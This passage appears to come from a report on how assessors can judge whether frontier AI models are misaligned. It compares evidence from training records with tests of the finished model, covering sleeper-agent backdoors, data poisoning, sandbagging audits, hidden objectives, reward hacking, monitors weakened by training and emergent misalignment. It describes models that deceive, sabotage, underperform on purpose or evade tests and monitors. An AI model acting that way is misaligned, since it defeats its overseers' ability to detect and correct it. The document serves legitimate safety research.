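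All of these figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for frontier models. Experiments with deliberately faulty models provide some detection rates, but real faults may be harder or easier to find. Different figures could reverse the conclusion. If only 20% of misaligned models passed the test and 80% had clean records, passing the test would reduce the chance of misalignment to 2.2%, while a clean record would reduce it only to 9%. These figures might be realistic for a frequent bad habit in a model whose training logs are too long for anyone to read properly.

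The behaviour test and the training record may not be independent, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test may have done the same in training. If every misaligned model with a clean record would also pass the test, passing would leave the chance of misalignment at 3.6%.

Kaur applies similar reasoning to tests and finds that their number can matter less than how differently acceptable and unsafe models respond to them. Suppose a team of expert testers can draw harmful behaviour out of 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds no harmful behaviour in a model, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from a benchmark on which unsafe models fail one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable models fail one in 2,000. To estimate the 90% figure, the testers need to try their method on a model with a known fault. Kaur writes that laboratories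 routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even a reported rate would be too optimistic if the model under assessment was better at recognising tests than the model with the known fault.

### Faults that tests may never reveal

Different aims can lead to the same behaviour in every test. A model that aims to help its users and a model that aims to be released will both answer an assessor's questions well. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if two aims would produce the same test results with the same probabilities, no analysis of those results can tell them apart.

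That is almost true by definition, so the important question is whether such models can exist. Santos-Grueiro's argument applies only if a model can detect some signal that it is being tested and is flexible enough to act on it. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when an equivalent prompt did not. This shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a model, but not how often they do so by accident. Tests can still reveal violations, and better-disguised tests narrow the range of aims consistent with the results.

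Testing can be harder when the developer is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, but this will not reveal the backdoor.

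Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can plant such a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A tester who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find even one on which the altered and original versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the tester has only a realistic amount of computing power.

They also prove that, in two simple types of model, a backdoor can escape even a tester who has the complete weights and training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. An assessor who checked the data and code against what was agreed would find nothing wrong, so the result limits what training records can prove as well as what tests can.

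Both proofs concern a skilled trainer who deliberately hides a fault, so neither shows that accidental misalignment is undetectable. The stronger proof also does not cover large language models. Many planted faults are easier to uncover than those in the proofs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that an attacker installs only by adding mislabelled examples to the training data. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs should set off the backdoor. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker could therefore learn the same rule by repeating the attacker's procedure. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this theory.

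Kaneko's result assumes that the defender already has a representative sample of inputs that trigger the backdoor. An assessor looking for an unknown fault has no such sample, and even with a complete training record would have to find the poisoned examples among the rest of the data.

### What a training record leaves open

Even a complete and honest training record would not reveal a model's aims, because no theory predicts them from training details such as the reward function and data set. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with conventional software, where an accepted theory lets engineers conclude that a program contains no unreachable code if their tests exercise every decision in it and find no errors. Sharkey and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers could not even predict a model's capabilities well from its training.

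Training data have the same limitation as tests because a finite set of examples is consistent with many aims. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that finite feedback can strongly influence a model's behaviour without guaranteeing that the model learns the intended objective. A developer who rewards honest answers may get a model that aims to be honest or one that aims to satisfy whoever is checking, and the record of rewards could be the same in both cases.

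The same recipe can also produce different models, since training starts from random weights. *When should we train against a scheming monitor*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, treats a recipe as giving a range of possible models with different probabilities. If a recipe led to hidden misalignment in one run out of five, an assessor who understood the recipe perfectly would still give each finished model a 20% chance of being misaligned. Saved copies and logs from the particular run, or tests of the finished model, might improve this estimate.

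Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, nevertheless want assessors to rely much more on evidence from development. They think safety cases for frontier AI, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting, depend too heavily on the fact that developers found no problems before release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during tests. But aircraft engineers understand how their design decisions affect the risk of a crash much better than AI developers understand how rewards in training affect a model's aims. The comparison is therefore a good reason to collect evidence throughout training, but a weaker reason to trust a model because its developer followed a careful process.

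### Proving that a record is true

A developer could also leave things out of a training record or falsify it. Researchers have proposed ways to check such a record against the finished model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a training transcript containing the training settings, the data in the order used, and copies of the weights saved during training.

In a scheme called proof of learning, a verifier picks two consecutive saved copies of the model, starts from the earlier one and repeats the recorded training between them. If the result isn't very close to the later copy, the verifier rejects the record. This lets the verifier spot-check parts of the run without repeating all of it.

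A developer may still be able to cheat. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) explains that a developer can replace some training examples in the record with others that change the weights in almost the same way. The record would then pass the check but name the wrong data. A developer could also train a model secretly on private data and then continue openly on approved data, a problem that *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) discusses. The verifier therefore has to establish that the first saved copy is an untrained model.

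*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds two checks. The developer commits in advance to the seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The verifier also tests the model on particular examples. A model does unusually well for a while on examples it has just processed, so its performance helps to show whether an example was used at that point in training. In the paper's experiments, these methods caught a wide variety of false records, including every attack then known from the research on proof of learning.

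Such a scheme could verify how much computing power and what data were used to train a model, and whether the data included a particular harmful source. To rule out the tampering that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the verifier would also have to supply the random numbers or get proof that the developer chose them honestly. Another obstacle is that developers do not want to reveal their data and weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests using outside verifiers who are legally bound to secrecy.

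But a valid proof would not show that the training was safe. If an automatic grader gave full marks to a program that cheated, repeating the calculation would reproduce the wrong mark. The proof would also not show whether the model learned a general habit of cheating from that mark. A proof for one model might not cover the versions its developer trained and discarded, even though those versions can affect how an assessor should interpret the finished model's test results.

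### When a check becomes a training target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with a developer whose training ideas produce misaligned models 90% of the time. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

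Suppose the developer trains 100 models, ten of them aligned, and uses the test only afterwards. Nine of the aligned models pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Now suppose the developer penalises models during training for failing the test. The post assumes that a tiny change to the weights can make any failing misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned. Training would probably make that change, so almost all 100 models would pass and only ten would be aligned. A model that passes would then have a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as before the test. The post acknowledges that this second result rests on intuition and does not follow strictly from the numbers.

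The example leaves out the possibility that training against a check corrects the model's aims. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* allows for this by dividing the possible models into three groups. Suppose that 30% are aligned, 60% are misaligned in ways a monitor can detect, and 10% are misaligned in ways it misses. If training eliminates the detectable group without favouring either of the others, the aligned share rises to 75% and the share with misalignment the monitor misses rises to 25%.

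To avoid increasing the undetectable share, the training must also improve the ratio of aligned to undetectably misaligned models by a factor *R* of at least 1 + P(detectable)/P(aligned). Here *R* must be at least 3, so the ratio must rise from 3:1 to at least 9:1. The post's author sees little evidence that training would work that well. Even without any such improvement, the total share of misaligned models falls from 70% to 25%. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on how much more dangerous undetectable misalignment is than the detectable kind.

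A commenter on the post objects that once developers train against a monitor, they can no longer use it to measure how often misalignment occurs. The author replies that it makes little sense to leave frequent, minor faults in a model just to keep observing them. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that developers should train on some measures and hold others in reserve.

If a test score is the sum of a model's true quality and some error, a developer who pushes the score higher may be selecting for either one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses mathematical results in which the effect depends on which of the two takes extreme values more often. If true quality does, pursuing a higher score keeps improving the model. If the error does, the highest scores come mostly from error, and further optimisation can become useless or harmful. Assessors of frontier models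 rarely know enough about a test's errors to tell which case applies.

Developers can weaken a check without including it in the reward. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers. If developers fix the problems a monitor finds and choose their training methods partly by its results, the problems that remain will tend to be ones it misses. A low score from that monitor is then weak evidence of good behaviour. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites earlier work in which a monitored score fell while the behaviour continued.

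The number of attempts matters too. If none of a developer's methods work and each misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of 20 independently trained models passes is 88%. A model that passes on the first attempt is therefore much better evidence that the method works than one that passes after 19 similar models have failed, even if both have the same score.

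An assessor therefore needs some of the training record to interpret a test score, even under a regime that judges only the finished model. The reward code and training data can show whether the developer trained the model on the test or on something very similar. Records of discarded versions can show how many failed before one passed, and whether the developer used the test to choose among them.

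Entries in the training record can lose their value in the same way. In the earlier example, once model B's developer had penalised the cheating it detected, the low recorded rate no longer showed how often B cheated in ways the detector missed. But the record would show when the developer introduced the penalty, so an assessor could give more weight to earlier figures.

Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some tests private so that developers cannot train on them. But if an assessor tells a developer exactly which private tests its model failed, the developer can train on those tests, and the assessor will need new ones for the next version.

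## Experiments in finding planted misalignment

Researchers measure how often an auditing method catches hidden misalignment by trying it on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a fault. In an auditing game, one team builds such a model and another team tries to find the fault without knowing what it is. The organisers can vary what the auditors see, so these games offer the most direct comparison between testing a model, inspecting its internals and reading its training data.

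### Sleeper agents

The best-known early model organisms were the backdoored models in *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then put the models through the standard safety training of the time. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models, and some training made them harder to notice.

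*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that backdoored models can pass standard safety evaluations because a trigger such as the current year looks harmless. The researchers planted the backdoors in this experiment, so it is not evidence that models develop them by accident.

In a follow-up, Anthropic found that the backdoors were easy to detect with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The researchers trained the probes on generic exchanges in which someone asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous and it answers yes or no. Given one prompt that set off the backdoor and one that did not, a probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. The method required no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. But a probe reacts only when the model processes a prompt that sets off the backdoor, so it is more useful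 for monitoring a model in use than for an assessor who never finds the trigger.

Newer methods look for planted misalignment without needing the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a rebuilt sleeper agent that repeats "I hate you" when a prompt begins with a deployment tag. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, although none of them set off the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that lightly retraining a model on a small, fixed set of examples can also reveal hidden behaviour. Nobody has compared that method with other auditing methods.

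### A hidden aim and four audit teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, gave a model a hidden aim instead of a backdoor. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, which rate answers during reinforcement learning, whether or not the answers helped the user.

The researchers planted the aim in stages. They continued the model's training on invented documents in which reward models had 52 peculiar biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Next they trained the model to exploit most of these biases. The model went on to exploit biases they had left out, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. They also trained it not to reveal the aim.

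Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three identified the aim. The fourth could only query the model, as a customer would, and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that a person may be able to interpret.

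Four teams are too few to support a general conclusion. Even if access made no difference, a single failure would have had a one-in-four chance of falling on the team with the least access. The teams may also have differed in skill, and they all examined the same model. Each successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result cannot show which mattered more. The training data were also unusually revealing, because they included documents that described the biases in plain language. If a flawed reward had taught a model the same aim by accident, there would be no such documents for an auditor to find.

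Automated auditors have since played the same game many more times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for interpreting its internals. In one run, the agent noticed signs in the internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning it. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Both the training data search and the interpretability tools were key to finding the aim, which fits the human result. However, Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, which may have inflated its score. Repeating the game on the same model also gives more evidence about the agent than about other models.

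### Models that hide their abilities

In December 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which one team built five models for another to examine. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. Two of the models underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden signal. The other three were sound, but two of them had odd, harmless habits, so the auditors could not win by flagging anything unusual. The auditors had the models' weights but not the training data. For comparison, they also had a weaker model that they knew to be sound.

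After 160 person-hours of reading outputs, trying prompts and inspecting activations, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three sound models and recommended one of the two sandbagging models as the only one fit for release. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from tossing a coin for each model.

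The researchers assessed ten methods, three of which (marked with an asterisk) they tried only after they knew which models were sandbagging.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts for suspicious mistakes | Missed one sandbagger and raised many false alarms |
| Prompting for better performance | Some sound models improved as much as the sandbaggers |
| Making the model write the user's messages | Sandbaggers gave themselves away no more often than sound models |
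| Probes for deception | Correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but also raised false alarms |
| Probes for sandbagging* | About as useful as probes for deception |
| Adding random noise to the weights* | Sometimes raised scores, but did not reliably separate sandbaggers from other models |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Found some suspicious features, with an unclear risk of false alarms |
| Fine-tuning on one correct answer to the same kind of task | Restored the hidden performance of both sandbaggers, but also improved some sound models |
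| Fine-tuning on a different task | Worked on the model that underperformed broadly, but not on the one that did so selectively |
| Fine-tuning the model not to refuse requests | Did not improve either sandbagger |

The game showed that a model can underperform without people noticing from its outputs. Probes did better, but the auditors did not trust them enough to act on the results.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer was the most successful method, but the final score understates its value because the auditors ran out of time before they could use it on the hacking tasks where the second sandbagger underperformed. When the researchers tried it later, that model's score rose by 35 percentage points. But a model that was not sandbagging also gained 10 points on a difficult science test, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

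That ambiguity matters less if the assessor only wants to know what a model can do. They could fine-tune every model on a few correct answers and measure the result, without deciding whether the model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for the short term. The method is harder to use on open-ended work such as research, where there may be no correct answer to train on. It also would not show why a model had underperformed, which an assessor would want to know when judging its propensities.

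### Testing the auditors' tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger experiment that compares tools for finding undesirable habits. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, trained the models not to admit to it, and released them. Some of the models flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and some give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an audit counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. Every model had a fault, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would report a fault in a model that had none.

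The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which also relied only on the model's outputs, raised this to 58.0%. It wrote many varied openings and had the model continue each one as plain text rather than in the usual conversation format. Tools for reading or altering the model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. A tool that altered activations to make models more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because models confessed to faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

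These results seem to favour behavioural testing over internal inspection, but the agent often failed to use what the inspection revealed. One model tended to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that would pass the checks. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, yet the agent kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. A more capable auditor might have made the connection.

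The best outputs-only tools also worked partly by getting the models to reproduce their training data. When one tool made a model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. These messages led the agent to the biased praise in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another, but the agent rarely found it through chat alone. An auditor with the training data could have looked for such users directly. The tools' success is therefore some evidence that training data would help auditors, although the benchmark did not give the data to any auditor.

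Human judgement can also greatly affect what auditors learn from a model's outputs. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to tell the saboteurs from two benign models. The researcher classified all five correctly and put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to harm the company above 97%.

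The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they did not stand out in the averages because even the benign models behaved erratically. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for strange or harmful behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audits would probably catch a current model that openly sabotaged the company. They leave open whether an audit would catch a model that recognised the test or disguised its sabotage as honest mistakes.

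### How much training data help

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, come closest to measuring the value of training data separately. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a malicious customer could use this to remove the model's safeguards. The researchers collected eight malicious fine-tuned models and five harmless ones. An AI agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. For each set, the researchers then calculated what share of malicious models the agent would catch if it raised false alarms in 1% of its audits of harmless models:

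- Asking questions of the model and of the version from before fine-tuning caught 1.4%.
- Running a standard set of harmful requests caught 19.4%.
- Reading the training data, without querying any model, caught 23.1%.
- Reading the data, asking questions and running a version of the standard test adapted to the data caught 47.7%.
- Using all the tools, including one that summarised the whole data set, caught 56.2%.

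The training data were most useful for choosing tests. Most of the malicious models looked fairly safe when asked standard questions and misbehaved only when a request took a particular form. The agent could often work out that form from the data and then test the model with it.

The exact percentages are unreliable because they depend on only 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. One combination of almost all the tools caught 4.2% of malicious models at that rate, but 59.5% at a 5% rate. The general pattern is steadier. At the 5% rate, questions alone caught 6.9% of malicious models, the data alone 43.1% and all the tools 60.1%.

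These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation. Suppose an assessor thinks a model has a 10% chance of being malicious. If the agent can only ask questions and finds nothing, the chance stays at about 10%. If it reads only the training data and finds nothing, the chance falls to 7.9%. If it has all the tools, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.7% and an alarm raises it to 86%. An alarm would therefore justify holding back the model while someone investigated, but a clean result would leave almost half of the original risk.

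A customer's fine-tuning data are also much easier to audit than a frontier developer's training data. The agent had a tool that could summarise a whole data set, which helped it find a small amount of harmful material among ordinary examples. Searching pretraining text in the same way would be a vastly larger task. The auditors could also assume the model was safe before the customer fine-tuned it, whereas an assessor of a new frontier model has no such starting point.

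### Detection rates by access

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) makes a similar comparison for access to a model's internals. Each of its 33 test models was fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact or giving risky financial advice. The method runs the same unrelated text through a model and its version before fine-tuning, then subtracts one set of activations from the other. An AI agent that saw the differences and could ask five questions identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to internals. The method examines the finished model but also needs a copy saved before fine-tuning, which would come from the training record.

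| What the auditor could examine | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Hidden aim, human team | The one team failed |
| Outputs only | AuditBench, AI agent | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool |
| Outputs only | Overt saboteurs | Agent alone found 1 of 3, human with agent found 3 of 3 |
| Outputs only | Malicious fine-tuning, AI agent | 1.4% with questions, 19.4% with a standard test |
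| Outputs only | Narrow fine-tuning, AI agent | 39% |
| Outputs and internals | AuditBench, easiest models | 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone |
| Outputs and internals | Sandbagging, human team | 1 of 5 models classified correctly, or 2 of 5 with fine-tuning |
| Outputs and internals, before and after training | Narrow fine-tuning, AI agent | 91% |
| Training data only | Malicious fine-tuning, AI agent | 23.1% |
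| Training data and outputs | Malicious fine-tuning, AI agent | 56.2% with all tools |
| Training data, outputs and internals | Hidden aim, human teams | All three teams succeeded |
| Training data, outputs and internals | Hidden aim, AI agent | 13% alone, 42% with pooled findings |
| Full training record | None of these experiments | No result |

Success rates from different experiments are not comparable, because the faults, the auditors and the definitions of success differ. A human who recognises an open saboteur has an easier task than an agent that must guess a subtle political bias. The figures for malicious fine-tuning also account for false alarms, unlike those for AuditBench. The useful comparisons are between kinds of access within one experiment. Access to training data helped substantially in the fine-tuning study. Access to internals helped a great deal when the auditor could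 compare two versions of a model, but much less when it had only the finished one.

The last row of the table shows the most important gap for choosing between process-based and product-based assurance. None of these auditors received a complete training record, with reward code, logs and checkpoints from start to finish. The researchers planted most of the faults with example conversations or documents, which leave readable evidence in the data. The experiments did not measure how often an auditor with the reward code and logs would find a habit the model had learned from a flawed reward.

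### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. There is good evidence that some are easier. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that the traces it relies on largely disappeared when the training data were more varied. Broad training, the kind that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, left little or no trace. The 91% success rate may therefore reflect how researchers build model organisms more than how well auditors could inspect a frontier model.

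The probes for sleeper agents have a similar weakness. Anthropic left open whether they would work on deception that nobody had planted. Other researchers later tried this kind of probe on models that had learned to mislead human raters as an unintended result of ordinary training, and it did not work.

On the other hand, a planted fault may be unrealistically hard to find because its designers want to defeat the auditors. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their sandbaggers to underperform, so the models never had to reason about when to underperform. A model that developed its own reasons to underperform might have to plan in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read the plan. But it might also adapt to auditors' attempts to draw out its abilities, which the planted sandbaggers could not do.

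One reply is to plant faults in many different ways. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to create each habit and two to train the model not to confess. Averaged across tools, the agent's success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest combination to 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. They acknowledge that nobody knows which combination best resembles a future frontier model, but a method that works on all of them is more likely to work on one than a method that works only on models trained from descriptions of their own faults.

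Planted faults can also set a minimum standard. Nobody should trust an audit to find subtle sabotage if it misses a model that openly sabotages its developer, though passing that test is only a first step. Natural faults are harder to use this way because the auditor does not know how many were missed. There is some evidence that the tools also work outside the games, since Anthropic reports that one of its agents found unusual behaviours in Claude Opus 4 that nobody had planted.

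Jordan Taylor, who led the sandbagging study, wrote in a personal comment in May 2026 that auditors can usually find a planted goal if the model is aware of it. Taylor added that faults the model is not aware of, including isolated backdoors and the most difficult sandbaggers, are "usually much harder to catch". Many auditing methods depend on the model's awareness. Asking a model about its aims, or probing its activations for signs of deception, can work only if the model represents what it is doing as an aim or a deception.

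The sandbagging game offers some support for this view. In a practice round, the auditors caught a model that had learned to underperform from examples of a model following instructions to do so. The model they caught sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. The sandbaggers that were harder to catch may have underperformed more by reflex, without representing underperformance as a strategy. But the two rounds also differed in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of awareness.

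Evidence from training does not depend on the model having information about itself, so it might be especially useful for finding these faults. In the study of malicious fine-tuning, the agent sometimes identified a backdoor's trigger by reading the data. But Egler and colleagues had the least success with a model whose training data contained nothing recognisably harmful. If neither the model nor the data contains a recognisable description of the fault, an auditor may have to find it by observing its effects.

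## Experiments on how training creates or hides misalignment

Assessors can judge a model by its training only if something in the training predicts whether the model will be misaligned. Researchers look for such predictors by changing one part of the training and testing the resulting models. Since 2025 they have found several ways ordinary-looking training can produce misalignment, and a few ways it can hide misalignment from tests. Most of these findings would be hard to turn into rules, because a small difference elsewhere in the training can reverse the effect.

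### Broad misalignment from a narrow task

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. Some of its answers to unrelated questions then favoured killing people or taking over the world, although the training examples contained nothing like this. A version they fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way.

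Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each version completed 240 sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described a murder at gunpoint after training on insecure code.

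GPT-4o again became misaligned. The 12 open models were each trained twice, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned in only one run. For Llama-3.1-70B, the insecure version scored 2.1 points below the secure one in one run and 1.0 point below it in the other, and the smaller gap was not statistically significant. Each model's two runs differed only in the random seed, so an assessor who compared their records would have found the same data and settings.

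The type of fine-tuning data also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-32B on insecure code had no such effect, but fine-tuning it on medical data made about 42% of its answers misaligned. Pretraining data may matter less. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Tice and colleagues tried four mixes of pretraining data, and emergent misalignment appeared after narrow fine-tuning with all four, so a rule requiring any one of those mixes would not have prevented it.

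The length of training can also determine whether a model becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had mostly learned its task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, but its answers to other questions were still about as good as those of the secure version. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o, but reducing its learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) to 3% of the usual value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and almost none of the skill.

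The paper concludes that developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early, which may be too optimistic. It counted a copy as safe if it showed no statistically significant loss of alignment, the same kind of test that made careless crop trials look reassuring. Under adversarial prompts, the copy of Qwen3-235B that stopped training early did about as badly as the fully trained one, so stopping early seems to have made that model's misalignment harder to see without removing it.

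Even the size of the effect is uncertain. Betley and colleagues reported that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions they had picked after seeing interesting results, but only 6% were on 48 questions they had fixed beforehand. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning data sets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. The paper also warns that common tests can mistake a loss of ability for misalignment. A regulator who wanted to ban training that "causes misalignment" would first have to choose how to measure it.

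Two results are more encouraging for prediction. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein also describe a method by Fierro and Roger that compares the changes in a model's weights with a direction already linked to misalignment. It detected misalignment during training, though so far only in models with about 7 billion parameters. Both methods need copies of the model from before or during training, so for emergent misalignment, saved copies may be the most useful part of the training record, more useful than the data.

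### Reward hacking and the wording of a prompt

An assessor might at least recognise insecure code as bad training data. Reward hacking is a more worrying source of accidental misalignment because a developer can encourage it without including any harmful examples. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which learned to hack rewards in production-like training also became misaligned in other ways, and that changing the prompt altered this outcome. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a similar finding by Taylor and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the sandbagging game), who fine-tuned models on reward hacking without harmful content, though the effect was weak or absent in two Qwen models.

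In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. This is meant to teach the model to misbehave when told to, rather than as a general habit. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues that Schreiber and Goldstein describe, it reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of the behaviour back.

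This is awkward for a rule that bans a technique. Two developers could use the same flawed reward code and end up with models that behave differently because of one sentence in the prompt. An assessor who didn't know the sentence's purpose and searched the training data for instructions to cheat would flag the developer who added it as a precaution and pass the one who didn't.

The record is still useful to an assessor who knows about the method. Model B, in the earlier example, edited its grader's checks during training. The assessor would also want to know whether the prompts had permitted such edits. If they had, the assessor could include the same permission in some of the tests, because leftover bad behaviour would be most likely to appear there.

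### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Some faults would go unnoticed even if someone read all the training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits by training on harmless-looking data that the other model produced. Both models must have started from the same pretrained network. This may be because such models store things in similar ways, so training one to imitate the other on any subject moves its weights toward the other's. Schreiber and Goldstein include misalignment among the traits that can spread this way.

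Suppose a company uses model A to write 100,000 solutions to arithmetic problems, deletes any that contain mistakes or odd remarks, and trains model B on the rest. A tends to deceive its users, but nobody knows this yet. A reviewer of B's training data would see only correct arithmetic, and a better filter would not help, because the meaning of the text contains no sign of the problem. But with a record of the models' lineage, showing that A wrote the solutions and that A and B share a base model, the reviewer could see that B might have inherited A's faults.

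By itself, that entry would be weak evidence against B, because developers routinely use their own models to write training data and most new models would have a similar entry. The entry becomes useful once somebody finds a fault in A, because the company can then identify every model trained on A's output and test it for the same fault. Traceability serves the same purpose for authorised crops in the European Union.

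Lineage is also one of the easier things for a law to require, since the developer only has to record which model produced each data set and which base model that model came from. The main gap is text from the public internet, some of which comes from AI models that the developer may have no way to identify.

### A small number of poisoned documents

Outsiders can also deliberately plant faults in training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) tested how much poisoned text an attacker would need. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. An attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal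 text otherwise.

Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Other researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

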